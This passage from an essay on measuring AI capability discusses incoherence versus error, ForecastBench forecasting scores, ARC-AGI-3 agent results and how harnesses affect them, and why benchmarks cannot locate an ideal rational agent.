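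As with the shares that Li and colleagues report, a rise in incoherence doesn't mean that a system has become less reliable. Suppose the right answer is 0. A small model's answers average 3 with a variance of 1, so its mean squared error is 3² + 1 = 10, and its incoherence is 10%. A larger model's answers average 1 with a variance of 0.5. Its bias and variance are both lower, and its error is 1.5, but its incoherence is 33%.

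The two studies are compatible because larger models can give more consistent answers about what they prefer while a growing share of their remaining mistakes is random. But Hägele and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that a very capable system will fail mainly by steering efficiently towards the wrong goal.

### Forecasting contests and unfamiliar games

Forecasting contests give a cleaner measure of prediction, because the answers don't exist yet when the forecasters reply. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called ForecastBench, which uses the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and a perfect forecaster gets 0. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for a group of people with outstanding records and 0.101 for the best language model, after adjusting for question difficulty. Extrapolating from earlier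 models, it expected language models to match the group in late 2026.

These questions are about events that the forecaster doesn't influence. ARC-AGI-3 instead puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the agent has to act to find out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

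AI systems have therefore improved at both forecasting and acting, but this is only weak evidence that the two abilities are linked, because developers have been adding computing power, data and training of every kind at the same time. The scores for the two abilities also have no common unit, so nobody can use them to tell which is improving faster.

### One model with two scores

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores from the same day for the same model, run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model, carries out the actions it picks and determines how much of the past it can see. The model scored 62.7% with the harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's record of events.

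If an agent is whatever receives observations and chooses actions, the agent in this test is the model and the harness together. Li and colleagues' short program also changed the results without changing the model, by turning answers the model already gave into nearly perfect actions. A steering score therefore measures a model together with the software around it, just as Russell and Subramanian's standard assesses a program running on a particular machine.

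Comparisons between models are still meaningful, but the scores measure different things. Using the same harness for every model shows which does best with that harness, though it may suit some models better than others. A model's highest score with any harness shows what someone could get it to do, and a better harness might raise that score again. Neither score isolates the model's steering ability, because a model can't act without a harness. If the harness contained hints about the games, its designers would deserve some of the credit, as Chollet would insist. Features that only manage the record of events are more like giving the model a better memory.

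### Measuring the distance to an ideal

The designers of a test decide what counts as full marks, so a system that scores 99.9% isn't necessarily within 0.1% of an ideal agent. Measuring that gap requires knowing the best achievable result. Researchers know it for a small grid or a row of buttons whose average rewards they set themselves, but nobody knows it for running a company or choosing a line of research.

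How far a system falls short of perfect rationality also depends on the goal it is judged against. Okcu and colleagues had to infer their model's values from the same moves they were judging, and some of the moves they counted as mistakes would be correct if the model had different values. Any finite record of behaviour fits many utility functions, so experiments can show that a system falls short of a goal the experimenter set, but they can't show that it falls short of its own goal.

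A trend also can't show where progress will end. Suppose successive systems make errors on 16%, 9% and 5.5% of tasks. The error rate could be halving its distance to a floor of 2% with each new system. But if it fell by a constant proportion towards zero, the figures would be about 16%, 9% and 5%, and a test of a few hundred tasks is too small to distinguish 5.5% from 5%. No measurement of existing systems could locate Universal AI, the end point that Genewein and colleagues take from Hutter's mathematics.
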